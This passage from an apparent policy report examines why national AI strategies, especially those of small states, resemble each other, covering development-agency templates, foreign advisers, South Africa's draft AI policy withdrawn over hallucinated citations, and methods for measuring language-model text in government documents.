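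South Africa, which is not a small state, belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia, but its AI policy framework resembles the EU's approach, according to the German research institute GIGA (2025). So membership of a political bloc does not determine which model a government follows.

African governments may be borrowing the act's basic idea without passing a similar law. In March 2026 the OECD convened officials and experts from 12 African countries in Nairobi. Its report on the meeting favours stricter oversight for uses such as health care, justice and biometric identification, and lighter rules for less risky ones, much as the EU does. But it also says that countries needn't pass a comprehensive AI law straight away, and can often do better by strengthening their existing data protection and consumer laws. This is again partial copying, though here it may be deliberate, since a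 large new law would be no use without people to enforce it. The French and British governments' development bodies helped organise the workshop, so its conclusions may reflect the organisers' views as well as the participants'.

The American government has pushed in the opposite direction. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 62 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States argued for national security and growth, and GIGA noted that the EU itself was signalling a move towards deregulation. GIGA also expected countries with permissive rules to attract more business, at a greater risk of misuse, and said that flexible rules in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already attract talent and investment. A small state outside the EU therefore has a commercial reason to adopt rules like the EU's, which make it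 easier to sell there, and another to adopt lighter rules, which may attract companies that want to avoid the stricter ones. Governments that weigh these reasons differently will adopt less similar rules.

Technology deals seem to affect the systems governments build more than the text of their strategies. The OECD reports that Tunisia's main public computing centre for research is building cloud infrastructure with the Chinese company Huawei. Some African countries use the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in education and agriculture, partly because they can adapt it to local languages. Japan combines elements of European regulation with American technology, including a joint venture between SoftBank and OpenAI. Kyrgyzstan, a state of about seven million people, deals with Chinese, Russian and Western partners at the same time. None of these examples shows a foreign partner dictating the text of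 a strategy.

Two governments could promise public computing power in nearly the same words, and one could then build it with Huawei and the other with an American company. Researchers who compared only the strategies would find convergence, even though one country had come to depend on China and the other on the United States. A government that wants to stay on good terms with both powers has good reason to leave its suppliers out of its strategy.

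Rivalry between the powers may also give governments a new shared theme. Both the Paris statement and the BRICS group call for more national control over AI, though the BRICS governments put more emphasis on sharing technology among themselves. Faveri and Bhasin connect the newer strategies' interest in computing power and national data with growing international tensions. The strategies would then be similar because many governments worry about the same dependence. Their responses vary with their means. Egypt and Nigeria each have over 100 million people. Egypt has built its own Arabic language model, Karnak, which its administration uses to process documents, and Nigeria is developing Atlas for its three main languages and Nigerian-accented English. The OECD suggests that most African countries will do better with good local data, a few specialised models and shared computing centres, because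 neither building everything nor buying everything looks viable.

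## Templates from development agencies and consultancies

Aid agencies, international organisations and consultancies have published several templates for national AI strategies since 2019. Any government can use these, whereas regional bodies write blueprints for their own members. Some of the publishers also send advisers to help with the drafting.

### The World Bank's handbook

The most detailed template is the World Bank's *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), which gives policymakers a list of building blocks, a seven-step process and sample documents.

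The building blocks start with four foundations: connectivity, computing power, local data and skills. The blocks above these are rules for responsible AI, an "innovation ecosystem" of researchers, start-ups and investors, the use of AI in services and industries, and the people involved. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya drew these blocks from more than 30 existing strategies and say they are the topics strategies most often focus on.

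The process usually takes eight to ten months. Governments can repeat modules or use only some of them.

| Module | Main work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get set up | Choose a lead ministry and appoint a task force | A team with a clear mandate |
| 2. Map the landscape | Survey existing policies, infrastructure, skills and rules, and list the people to consult | An assessment of the starting point |
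| 3. Set the direction | Agree on objectives | Mission and vision statements |
| 4. Define the focus | Pick priority sectors, collect examples of AI in use, and analyse strengths and weaknesses | Five to eight "pillars" |
| 5. Shape actions | Compare the objectives with existing policy | Measurable actions with dates |
| 6. Prepare for implementation | Give each action an owner and an indicator | Plans for delivery and publicity |
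| 7. Adopt, launch and adjust | Adopt the strategy officially and monitor it | Progress reports and updates |

Bjurman Bergman and Appaya accept that a country may not need a national AI strategy and that its government may prefer sector rules, non-binding guidance or a section on AI in its digital strategy. The sample documents in their annexes are less neutral. The terms of reference for the task force begin with the purpose of writing an AI strategy for "Country X", and none of the suggested questions for the opening workshop asks whether the country needs one. A ministry that goes straight to the annexes has in effect already decided to write a strategy.

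The annexes also change the order of work. The pillars emerge in the fourth of the seven modules, after months of research. Under the sample terms of reference, however, the task force sets up a working group for each pillar before it reviews the literature or consults anybody, so the obvious source for the pillars is a ready-made list.

The workshop agenda leaves more room for local answers. Just over three of its six hours, which include lunch, are for discussion. Participants write on sticky notes what they think the country's development goals, main sectors and everyday problems are, and only then consider what AI could do. People in Fiji and Ghana would probably answer differently. The questions for the analysis of strengths and weaknesses are more leading. One is how the country can "position itself as a leader in AI within its region or globally", and another includes the suggestion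 of becoming a regional hub. Participants would find it hard to answer them all without promising leadership somewhere, as 59 of the 74 strategies Faveri and Bhasin studied do.

### Where the sample texts come from

One sample text in the handbook comes from Rwanda. To show how actions lead up to a mission, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya invent a government that wants AI to raise growth and living standards and to "position the country as a global innovator for responsible and inclusive AI". Rwanda's 2023 AI policy has the same mission, with "Rwanda" in place of "the country". The two sentences, of 25 and 23 words, share 20 words in the same order, which makes them 83 percent similar, measured in words. Pham and colleagues required 80 percent for a match between American bills. The handbook quotes Rwanda's mission elsewhere, so the source is not hidden, but a government that adapts the sample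 could borrow from Rwanda without knowing it.

The terms of reference also seem to have been used before. One line assigns the communications group to consult people on "the DE strategy", an abbreviation missing from the handbook's own list. It probably stands for "digital economy", which would mean that somebody adapted the terms from a template for a digital economy strategy. If a national AI task force's terms of reference also mentioned a "DE strategy", the task force would almost certainly have used the World Bank's template.

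The handbook's annex of foreign examples seems to contain a mistake. Under Brazil, it lists making AI a priority in "existing federal fellowship and service programs" and Presidential awards for young university researchers. These measures closely match an American executive order of February 2019. Brazil's strategy may describe the American order, and the compilers, who used a language model to translate the Portuguese, may have mistaken the description for Brazilian policy. If so, a ministry that used this entry as an example from another middle-income country would be copying the United States.

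Templates also go out of date. The handbook includes a table of common misconceptions about AI, with suggested answers for the public. It describes superintelligence as a theoretical concern and present systems as still far from it. A government that reused the table today would give its citizens a badly outdated answer.

### A process that needs a lot of people

Few small states could staff the whole process. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya list eight kinds of expertise for the task force, including data science, law, economics and project management. The sample terms of reference call for a steering committee, a communications group and a working group for each pillar, so a strategy with five to eight pillars needs seven to ten groups. The interviews recommended across the modules total 30 to 60, though a team can combine some.

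A ministry with two people working on AI could skip most of this, put the same two people in every group, or ask for outside help. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya describe three ways to organise the work: a dedicated team in one ministry, a small hub that draws on part-time specialists across government, or a partnership with foreign experts. They warn that foreign experts can limit the growth of local expertise and may lack the authority to assign tasks to ministries, so they want the government to lead the process and keep all the documents. This is good advice, but the governments that most need the help will find it hardest to follow.

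They are also cautious about foreign examples, because the field is young and there is little evidence of what works, but they suggest that citing other countries can "strengthen credibility with internal stakeholders". Citing a foreign policy can do that whether or not the policy worked, so this use of examples is closer to mimicry than to learning.

### Headings that recur

The World Economic Forum's *A Framework for Developing a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) is older and shorter. The Forum wanted to define a "minimum viable" strategy, meaning the least that a government should cover. Its team studied the plans of countries including Canada, Britain, the United States, India, France, Singapore, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, and interviewed officials who had developed national strategies. The Forum is more prescriptive than the World Bank and considers a strategy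 incomplete if it doesn't cover areas such as data protection and ethics, research, the workforce and strategic sectors.

Singapore is the only small state on that list, but the Forum takes its model analysis of strengths and weaknesses from another small state, Finland. The Finnish government listed its limited, uniform market as a strength, because it suits pilot projects, and its lack of economies of scale as a weakness. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya argue the opposite for large developing countries, saying that their size and diversity can make them good test beds for AI. Both arguments are reasonable, and together they let almost any country promise to be a test bed.

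Boston Consulting Group (BCG) begins its 2023 guide by asserting that every nation needs an AI strategy. BCG has a commercial interest in this claim because it advises governments on such strategies, and it developed its ASPIRE framework during that work. The letters stand for ambition, skills, policy and regulation, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem. After reviewing about 50 strategies, BCG sorted most countries into three types. Industry leaders, such as the United States and China, aim to lead across the board. Specialists, such as France and India, develop expertise to sell abroad. "National enablers", such as the Nordic countries, mainly use AI to improve their own economies and quality of life. Most other small states would presumably be enablers too.

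UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers a readiness questionnaire rather than an outline for a strategy. According to Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, about 50 countries have used it to find out how well prepared they are to use AI ethically. The answers can still influence a strategy, because the gaps they reveal are obvious ones for a government to promise to fill.

| Heading | World Bank handbook | "Minimum viable" strategy | ASPIRE | UNESCO assessment | How common in existing strategies |
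|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Innovation ecosystem | Research and links with industry | Research and innovation | Science | Support for research in 71 of 74 |
| Ethics and rules | Responsible AI | Data protection and ethics | Policy and regulation | Law and regulation | Ethical use in 68 of 74 |
| Skills | Competency | Workforce | Skills | Education | Building capacity in 61 of 74 |
| Ambition | Vision and mission | Objectives | Ambition | None | AI leadership in 59 of 74 |
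| Priority sectors | AI use cases | Strategic sectors | Part of ambition | None | Health care a priority in 25 of 30 |
| Infrastructure | Connectivity and computing power | Part of the target for capacity | None | Technology and infrastructure | Sustained attention in Radu's 25 |
| National security | None | None | None | None | A goal in 15 of 74 |

Research, ethics and skills appear in all four guides and in most strategies. The counts out of 74 come from Faveri and Bhasin, and the count out of 30 comes from World Bank staff.

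The templates also carry similar disclaimers. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya write that there is no "one-size-fits-all" model, and BCG uses the same phrase about setting research priorities. The Forum says that no two national strategies are alike in most respects. The IFC, the World Bank Group's arm for private business, says in its newer handbook on AI investment, "There is no single pathway." Governments that take these disclaimers seriously will use the templates' headings as a checklist, but adopting the headings is much easier than following the advice to depart from them.

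Guides can include items that are not common practice. The handbook's diagram of building blocks lists e-commerce among seven uses of AI, but only one of the 30 strategies that the World Bank's staff analysed gives priority to e-commerce and trade. Agriculture, education and manufacturing are each a priority in 13. If e-commerce became a common priority in strategies from 2026 onwards, the handbook would be one likely reason.

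### What a summary of strategies does to later ones

Three of these guides summarize strategies that already existed, so they were bound to resemble them. Their dates also limit how much of the convergence they can explain. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, published its strategy in 2018, before any of the guides, and is now a reference example in the World Bank's handbook. By the end of 2022, 68 of the 95 countries had a strategy. BCG's framework came out in 2023, so at most 27 countries could have used it for their first one. Even the short version of the World Bank's handbook, *Devising a Strategic Approach to AI*, appeared only in March 2025. Governments can still consult the guides when they revise their strategies.

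A guide that only summarises common practice can still make later strategies more alike. Suppose 60 percent of strategies contain a certain element, so that two random strategies agree on it, by both including it or both omitting it, with a probability of 0.52. A guide then recommends the element, and half of the next governments follow it while the other half write as before. Among the new strategies, 80 percent contain the element, and the probability that two of them agree on it rises to 0.68.

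Suppose the guide leaves out a rare element, one that appears in 20 percent of strategies, about as many as have a national security goal. If the governments that follow the guide also leave it out, the share might fall to 10 percent, which would raise agreement from 0.68 to 0.82. The numbers of followers are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. Common elements become more common and rare ones rarer, although nobody has argued against the rare ones.

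### Who took part

Outside advisers supported AI policymaking in several African countries. In January 2024, Melody Musoni of the European think tank ECDPM counted fewer than ten African countries with an AI strategy or policy. In *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024*, she credits the World Economic Forum, The Future Society, UNESCO and GIZ, among others, with a crucial role in supporting them. Two of the eight countries she names, Mauritius and Sierra Leone, are small states. But she describes the support as a joint effort, which doesn't mean that all of these bodies worked in each country.

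Her account is firmer on Namibia, a small state of about three million people. In 2022 its government and UNESCO issued a statement on AI in southern Africa, and they had since begun talks about applying UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO was therefore involved before Namibia had a national strategy, when an adviser can influence which questions a government asks.

GIZ, the German development agency, has the best-documented role in national AI policymaking, though none of the countries in its AI programme is a small state. The programme, FAIR Forward, works for the German development ministry, and one of its three goals is to develop policy frameworks for responsible AI. GIZ's *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024) compares the seven countries where the programme works. According to the playbook, FAIR Forward and a network of officials structured and supported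 the policy processes it describes, including those in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda. The Future Society also took part in Rwanda's process, and UN bodies took part in Ghana's.

The network itself may shape national strategies as much as any document does. It grew out of a 2021 training programme for AI policymakers from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and the Indian state of Telangana, and about 20 officials founded it in Cape Town in March 2022. People who learn a subject together tend to adopt the same idea of good practice, as DiMaggio and Powell argued about professional training. If that happened here, their countries' strategies could resemble each other even if no drafter used a template.

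A government can also draw on its own experts to write a strategy. Egypt's cabinet set up a national council of independent experts and members from across government, and the council's technical committee developed the strategy. Nigeria's ministry worked with local and international organisations to hold a four-day workshop, where more than 120 people produced a draft. Both countries have far more specialists to call on than a small state does.

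The role of consultancies is harder to establish from their own publications. BCG says it supports governments, but a general framework doesn't show what the firm delivered to any one of them. Consultancies also work with aid agencies. BCG and Japan's development agency, JICA, wrote the *Playbook for National AI Strategy and Implementation*, which has five headings: policy, competitiveness, enablers, infrastructure, and safety and governance.

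A contract would be better evidence of a consultancy's influence than a framework. It would show whether the firm had to write the strategy, compare other countries' policies or only run workshops, and whether the ministry had settled its aims before it signed. This matters most in a small state, where one firm could write most of the strategy. A tender notice or a page of acknowledgements there would be more useful to researchers than another comparison of strategy headings.

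To show that a template changed a decision, researchers would need to find a ministry that changed its plans because of one, for instance by choosing another priority sector or moving money. The advisers' presence and the shared headings don't show this, and even a contract wouldn't. In the clearest case of shared wording, Rwanda's mission statement, the text went from a government to the World Bank.

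### Did the advisers or the governments decide?

Kristophina Shilongo objects to the word "copying" because foreign advisers take part in the discussions themselves. Staff from the development agencies of countries like Germany and France "put forward ideas and the interests of their countries", she told Techpoint Africa. On her account, nobody has to copy a foreign text when people who know it are present. She is more worried about who is left out. She said that the African Union had not acknowledged several requests from her and her colleagues to work with it. Agbo Obinnaya, co-founder of the Nigerian start-up Case Radar, would also like a say in policies that affect companies like his.

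Governments would describe the same meetings differently, saying that they chose their partners and set the aims. Rwanda was selective about whom it worked with. Kwarkye's study of Rwanda and Ghana, *"We know what we are doing"*, found that policymaking there was more political than technical. The introduction to Anthony and colleagues' playbook is also about countries' "self-determination". But one author works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the others at GIZ, so the playbook is weak evidence that the governments were in charge.

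Both accounts can be true, since a government can choose GIZ for its own reasons and then hear mostly German ideas. But if advisers passed on their own country's approach, the strategies should have a similar emphasis. More than 70 percent of Germany's first strategy dealt with controlling AI's risks. Ghana's strategy, written with German support, focused more on development than on safety, according to Techpoint Africa. Shilongo herself says many African governments have concentrated on economic growth and neglected the risks to human rights and dignity.

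If the German advisers had brought German priorities with them, one would expect the opposite. GIZ's staff may not have promoted those priorities, because FAIR Forward's goals also include local innovation. Or they may have promoted them but secured only a heading in the policies. Shilongo says that the policies do mention ethics and human rights, "but where are the institutions to ensure these things?"

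## Strategies drafted with language models

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a ministry that is short of staff has also been able to have a language model outline a national AI strategy in a minute or so. Officials and consultants can use one to look for sources, translate foreign documents or edit their prose. Governments rarely disclose this use, but South Africa, which isn't a small state, had to.

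### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy around the end of March 2026. The communications department published it on 10 April and gave the public two months to comment, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by SAnews, the government's news agency.

Journalists at the news site News24 then checked the draft's 67 references by searching for the articles and writing to journal editors. News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) describes an article in an "AI Policy Journal" of which they could find no trace, and others in real journals that had never published them. The department called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. About a day later, on 26 April, the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew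 the draft and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue". He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

Reports differ on how many references were fake, but the figures are compatible. Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy* gives at least four, which the researcher Damien Charlotin found with his own software for detecting invented citations. News24 found at least six among the 67 references, or 9 percent. *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, gives at least 10 percent, but counts only academic references. Some of the 67 were not academic, such as submissions to the government's own inquiry, and six fakes would make 10 percent if 60 of the references were academic. Malatsi told Parliament that the maximum was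 six, according to iAfrica. But The Next Web pointed out that nobody had publicly confirmed that the other 61 were genuine, so "at least six" is the safest figure.

Parliament questioned the department on 26 May. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said that two officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. The department had suspended both. Malatsi had appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the new draft, though the department would still write it. On whether the government had the capability to lead AI policy, Malatsi said, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

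The rewrite has since fallen behind schedule. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported the cabinet's decision on 5 June, and the formal notice followed a week later. At that point the department planned to send a new draft to the cabinet by November 2026 and publish it in January 2027, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). In September, Malatsi promised the cabinet a draft by the end of the financial year in March 2027, as Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. The public will see it only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. On 24 November, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. The committee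 was also considering a proposal for a separate AI Act.

In another South African case, the home affairs department suspended two officials after finding AI-generated references in a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the cabinet had also approved, according to TechCentral (2026).

### What the fake references show

Invented references are good evidence that somebody used a language model without checking its output, but poor evidence that the model chose the policy. The law firm Fasken notes in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* that the draft built on a framework the department issued in 2024. Fasken expects the next draft to go in much the same direction because that framework still stands. DLA Piper adds that the drafters drew on the EU AI Act, UNESCO's principles and the OECD's recommendation on AI, and gave a central place to Ubuntu. Officials could have found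 all of these without a language model.

The department may have been right that deleting the fake references would have left the policy unchanged, since articles that don't exist can't have informed anyone's decision. But this also means that at least some of the reference list was there for show.

Jordan-Dyani suggested to Parliament that the references had a different source, a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair pressed her, she would not confirm this. The explanation is hard to believe because, of the five fake titles that News24 published, four are about South Africa and the fifth is about Africa, and a Chilean document would have little reason to cite them. More likely, a model made them up while somebody was using it to improve a South African text.

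The Chilean document is also interesting because it shows which foreign texts its drafters consulted, something researchers seldom learn. Language models make this kind of borrowing easier because they translate well. They could therefore also spread policies in the traditional way, by letting officials read strategies in languages they don't know.

The draft's list of principles is hard to trace to its source. DLA Piper summarizes them as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft has published the same six in the same order since 2018. The text would look the same whether a drafter took the list from Microsoft, from another document that had already done so, or from a chatbot. A chatbot could have suggested it because the list must appear many times in the text that models learn from.

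### Estimating machine-written text

Fake references can reveal that a language model helped write a particular document. Researchers estimate how much official text comes from language models overall by comparing word frequencies across many documents.

They start with texts from before ChatGPT, which people must have written. Then they have a model reduce each text to bullet points and write it out in full again, which gives them a machine-written version on the same subjects. Some words are much more common in the second collection. Newer documents are a mixture of the two kinds of writing, so a word should appear in them with this frequency:

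expected frequency = (1 − α) × *P* + α × *Q*

Here *P* is the word's frequency in human text, *Q* is its frequency in model text, and α is the share of the new text that comes from a model. In an invented example, "underscores" appears in 2 of every 1,000 human sentences, 42 of every 1,000 model sentences, and 8 of every 1,000 new sentences, so α is (8 − 2) / (42 − 2), or 15 percent.

Another word might point to 20 percent. Researchers therefore use a large vocabulary and choose the α that makes the whole new collection most probable, which means maximising

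sum over all sentences *x* of log((1 − α) × *P*(*x*) + α × *Q*(*x*))

where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of sentence *x* in human and model writing. With only the two words above, the best α would be between 15 and 20 percent. The method estimates a share for the collection and can't identify which documents a model helped to write.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied this method to 15,919 press releases from the United Nations' country teams, among other texts. They took *P* from 2019 and followed the releases up to September 2024. When they tested the method on mixtures of human and model text with known α, it consistently overestimated α by about three percentage points for the UN releases. The last column of the table corrects for this by using their test results to find the true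 α that corresponds to each estimate.

| Quarter | Published estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Mid-2023 | 10.1% | 7% |
| Mid-2024 | 13.7% | 11% |

The true share could still be higher. Liang and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because the method misses model text that people have edited heavily. The method also relies on patterns typical of the models that produced the comparison text, and estimates for corporate press releases were slightly higher when checked with a newer model. The UN data are more than two years old and include only websites in English.

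The regional figures also matter for strategies. Teams in Latin America and the Caribbean reached about 20 percent in 2024, compared with 11 to 14 percent elsewhere. Staff there may be using models to translate Spanish drafts into English, which would leave a model's vocabulary in text whose content people wrote.

Companies with few employees relied on language models more than larger ones did. Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially changed 3 to 4 percent of job advertisements overall by late 2023. Among firms that rarely advertise jobs, the share was 11 percent for those with fewer employees and 6 percent for the rest. If ministries behave like firms, those of small states probably use models more than most. But a firm's youth mattered even more than its small size, and ministries are usually old.

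### Signs in government documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan's *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (July 2026) is a pilot study of 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. It used Pangram, a commercial program that splits a document into passages, labels each as AI-generated or not, and reports the share flagged. The 2021 documents, which predate ChatGPT, scored close to zero, as expected. The 2026 figures cover the year up to 25 April.

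| Source | Documents in 2026 | Average share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, commentary in the Chinese army's newspaper | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry, work briefings | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the US defence research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
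| China's State Council, formal documents | 19 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Chinese official commentary on policies | 100 | 1% | 0–2% |
| *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal | 86 | 1% | 0–3% |
| Chinese ministries, formal documents | 65 | 0% | 0–1% |
| White House science office | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Only the first four sources show statistically significant signs of AI writing. Rules and other formal documents show almost none. Even at the Chinese internet regulator, the sample mixes rules with commentary, and one of the documents that Pangram flagged as entirely AI-written was an essay praising a new policy.

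A national strategy shares features with both kinds of text. It needs approval, often from a cabinet, like a rule, but it is persuasive prose, like an essay. The pilot is therefore weak evidence either way about strategies. Pangram also part-funded the study, and its program has had little independent testing in Chinese. The results may not apply to small states, which lack the large staffs that both governments have for drafting formal documents.

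Researchers could apply the mixture method to national AI strategies by taking *P* from those published up to 2021 and estimating α for those of 2024 and 2025. The main difficulty is that strategies were full of phrases like "foster a robust ecosystem" long before chatbots used them, so human and model text would be harder to tell apart than in press releases. Strategies since 2023 also discuss generative AI, so some of their new vocabulary would come from the subject.

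### Do different models write the same thing?

If governments use different models, their strategies will become more alike only if the models give similar answers. Several experiments suggest that they do.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, examines how language models answer open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. In one test, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Across a wider set of requests, software that compares meaning rated different models' answers 71 to 82 percent similar on average.

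Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave people and models the same standard creativity tests in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). The models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did.

Models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and others, covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models gave the same answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so asking a rival chatbot might not give a ministry an independent second opinion.

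None of these three studies used policy documents. The closest thing to a policy test came by accident in April 2025, when the US government announced new tariffs. Journalists worked out that each country's rate was its trade surplus with the United States divided by its exports there, then halved, with a minimum of 10 percent. The Verge reported in *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's* that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested something similar when asked for an easy way to even out trade. Officials may have asked a chatbot, but the formula is simple enough that they could have thought of it themselves.

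The experiments probably overstate how alike strategies would become, because the researchers gave every model the same short request. A drafter would normally add the country's development plan, statistics and meeting notes, and two governments that supply different material should get different text. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a 2026 study of more than 40,000 news articles, which found that writing styles became more alike as newsrooms adopted these tools, especially in local media. This suggests that some of the sameness persists in everyday use, at least in style.

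A direct test for strategies would be inexpensive. Researchers could ask several models to outline a strategy for Fiji, Estonia and Ghana, first with a one-line request and then with each country's own documents. They could then score the outlines with the codebook that Faveri and Bhasin applied to 74 published strategies. If the outlines for Fiji and Ghana were as similar as two outlines for Fiji, the choice of country would be having little effect on the outlines. If adding local documents removed the similarity, most of the risk would come from careless use.

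### What the dates rule out

Language models can't have caused similarities that existed before officials could use them, however alike the models' answers are. Of the 74 strategies, 51 date from 2022 or earlier. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Weaker models had existed for a few years, but few ministries are likely to have used them for drafting.

Only three of the 74 strategies lack support for research, so at least 48 of the 51 early ones include it. For each of the other common elements, the minimum is 51 minus the number of strategies that lack it.

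| Element | Documents with it, of 74 | Minimum among the 51 early ones | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for research | 71 | 48 | 94% |
| Ethical use | 68 | 45 | 88% |
| Building capacity | 61 | 38 | 75% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 36 | 71% |

Language models therefore didn't cause the agreement on research and ethics, and they can explain little of the agreement on capacity and leadership.

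The argument doesn't work for rare elements. For example, 23 documents list human rights as a goal, and 23 date from 2023 or later. In principle these could be the same documents, though that would be a strange coincidence.

It also doesn't show that models will have no effect from now on. If drafting takes eight to ten months, as the World Bank's handbook suggests, governments probably started some of the six strategies from 2023 before ChatGPT came out. The 17 from 2024 and 2025 are therefore the most likely to contain model-written text. Many of the governments still without a strategy are small or poor, and have the fewest people to write one or to check what a model has written.

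Language models could have the most influence on the parts of strategies that still differ. Jamaica and Canada both promise to build capacity, but by different means. If drafters in different countries ask a chatbot for five measures under the heading "skills", they may get much the same five, and their strategies would then share measures as well as topics. Researchers could look for this by using Faveri and Bhasin's narrower categories to compare strategies from before and after 2023.

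Shared errors could be a more precise clue, as they are for ordinary copying. If two governments cited the same nonexistent article, either one had copied the other or both had used similar models. Text-reuse software would easily find the shared reference, but it wouldn't show which had happened.

### The Emirates' plan to draft laws with AI

The United Arab Emirates, which has just over ten million people, openly plans to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose system is meant to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, track the effects of laws, and propose amendments. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. The Financial Times reported the plan in *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025) and noted that it was unclear which AI system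 the government would use.

According to the government's announcement, the system will also draw on policy research centres around the world so that the country can adapt good foreign laws to its own needs. The Dutch foreign ministry paid a think tank to review other countries' AI policies, and here a machine would do that work. This could be learning if the system compares the results of foreign laws, since its data on court rulings and public services would at least show how the country's own laws are working. If it only collects the laws of admired countries, it would be a faster form of mimicry.

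In June 2025 the government went further and announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The title shows ambition, but outsiders can't tell from it how much the system influences decisions. To judge that, they would need to see at least one law together with the amendments the system proposed and a record of which ones officials accepted.

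## What a small state gains and loses by copying

A ministry with two people can borrow most of an AI strategy from a neighbouring country, a handbook or a chatbot and have a presentable draft within weeks. Whether the country is better off depends on what the borrowed parts are needed for after the strategy's launch.

### What copying saves

The most obvious gain from copying is staff time. Officials who copy the usual chapters from other countries' strategies can spend the time they save on questions nobody abroad can answer for them, such as which hospital should get the first diagnostic tool.

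A familiar format also makes a country's strategy easier for outsiders to understand. A donor who deals with forty governments will find the lead ministry and the priority sectors faster under standard headings. The Global Center on AI Governance, which studies AI policy in Africa, argues that a separate strategy signals commitment and can give investors certainty about the rules. It also thinks that Kenya and Zambia, though neither is a small state, made partnerships easier by citing established ethical guidelines.

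There is little evidence that adopting an AI strategy brings in foreign money. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, found no foreign investment aimed at AI in Lesotho, which has a draft strategy. Gabon has no strategy, yet it has a World Bank digital project worth 72.4 million dollars. Two countries can't settle the matter, but donors evidently fund data centres in countries without an AI strategy.

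The case for compatibility is stronger. A global supplier won't redesign its product for a market of 400,000 people, so if a small state invents its own definition of a risky AI system, suppliers may ignore the definition or stay out of the market. The state's exporters also benefit if the rules at home match those in their customers' countries, which was part of the appeal of the EU's data protection law in Africa.

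Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), the best-known critics of institutional copying, accept in *Looking Like a State* that it is right for some tasks, such as vaccination and ending hyperinflation, which work in much the same way everywhere. They argue that it fails for services like teaching, which depend on large numbers of people using their judgement face to face. An AI strategy contains both kinds of task. A ministry can safely copy a definition, a contract clause or the form for a public register of AI systems. Training teachers, checking a hospital's software and hearing complaints depend more on judgement, so copying is less likely to work for them.

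### Laws that worked less well abroad

Lawyers call a law taken from another country a legal transplant. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested whether the way a country received its law affects how well the law works. They sorted 49 countries by the origin of their formal legal systems, most of which date from the nineteenth century. Ten countries had developed their own and 39 had taken theirs from abroad. Of those 39, they classed 11 as "receptive", because they had adapted the foreign law or their people already knew its principles, and the other 28 as "unreceptive".

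Berkowitz and colleagues then combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995, including the efficiency of the courts and the absence of corruption, into one index of how well legal institutions worked. Receptive countries did as well as the ten that had written their own law. Unreceptive ones scored 3.017 points lower, or 70 percent of a standard deviation, after allowing for the type of law and OECD membership. Each point on the index went with a rise of 0.329 in the logarithm of income per head, so the effect on income was:

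0.329 × 3.017 ≈ 0.99

A fall of 0.99 in the logarithm means that income per head was about 63 percent lower.

Berkowitz and colleagues compared shareholder and creditor rights between groups of countries with home-grown and transplanted law, and found no statistically significant difference in 19 of 22 comparisons. Someone who read only the statutes could not have told where the courts worked well, and a researcher who reads only AI strategies has the same problem.

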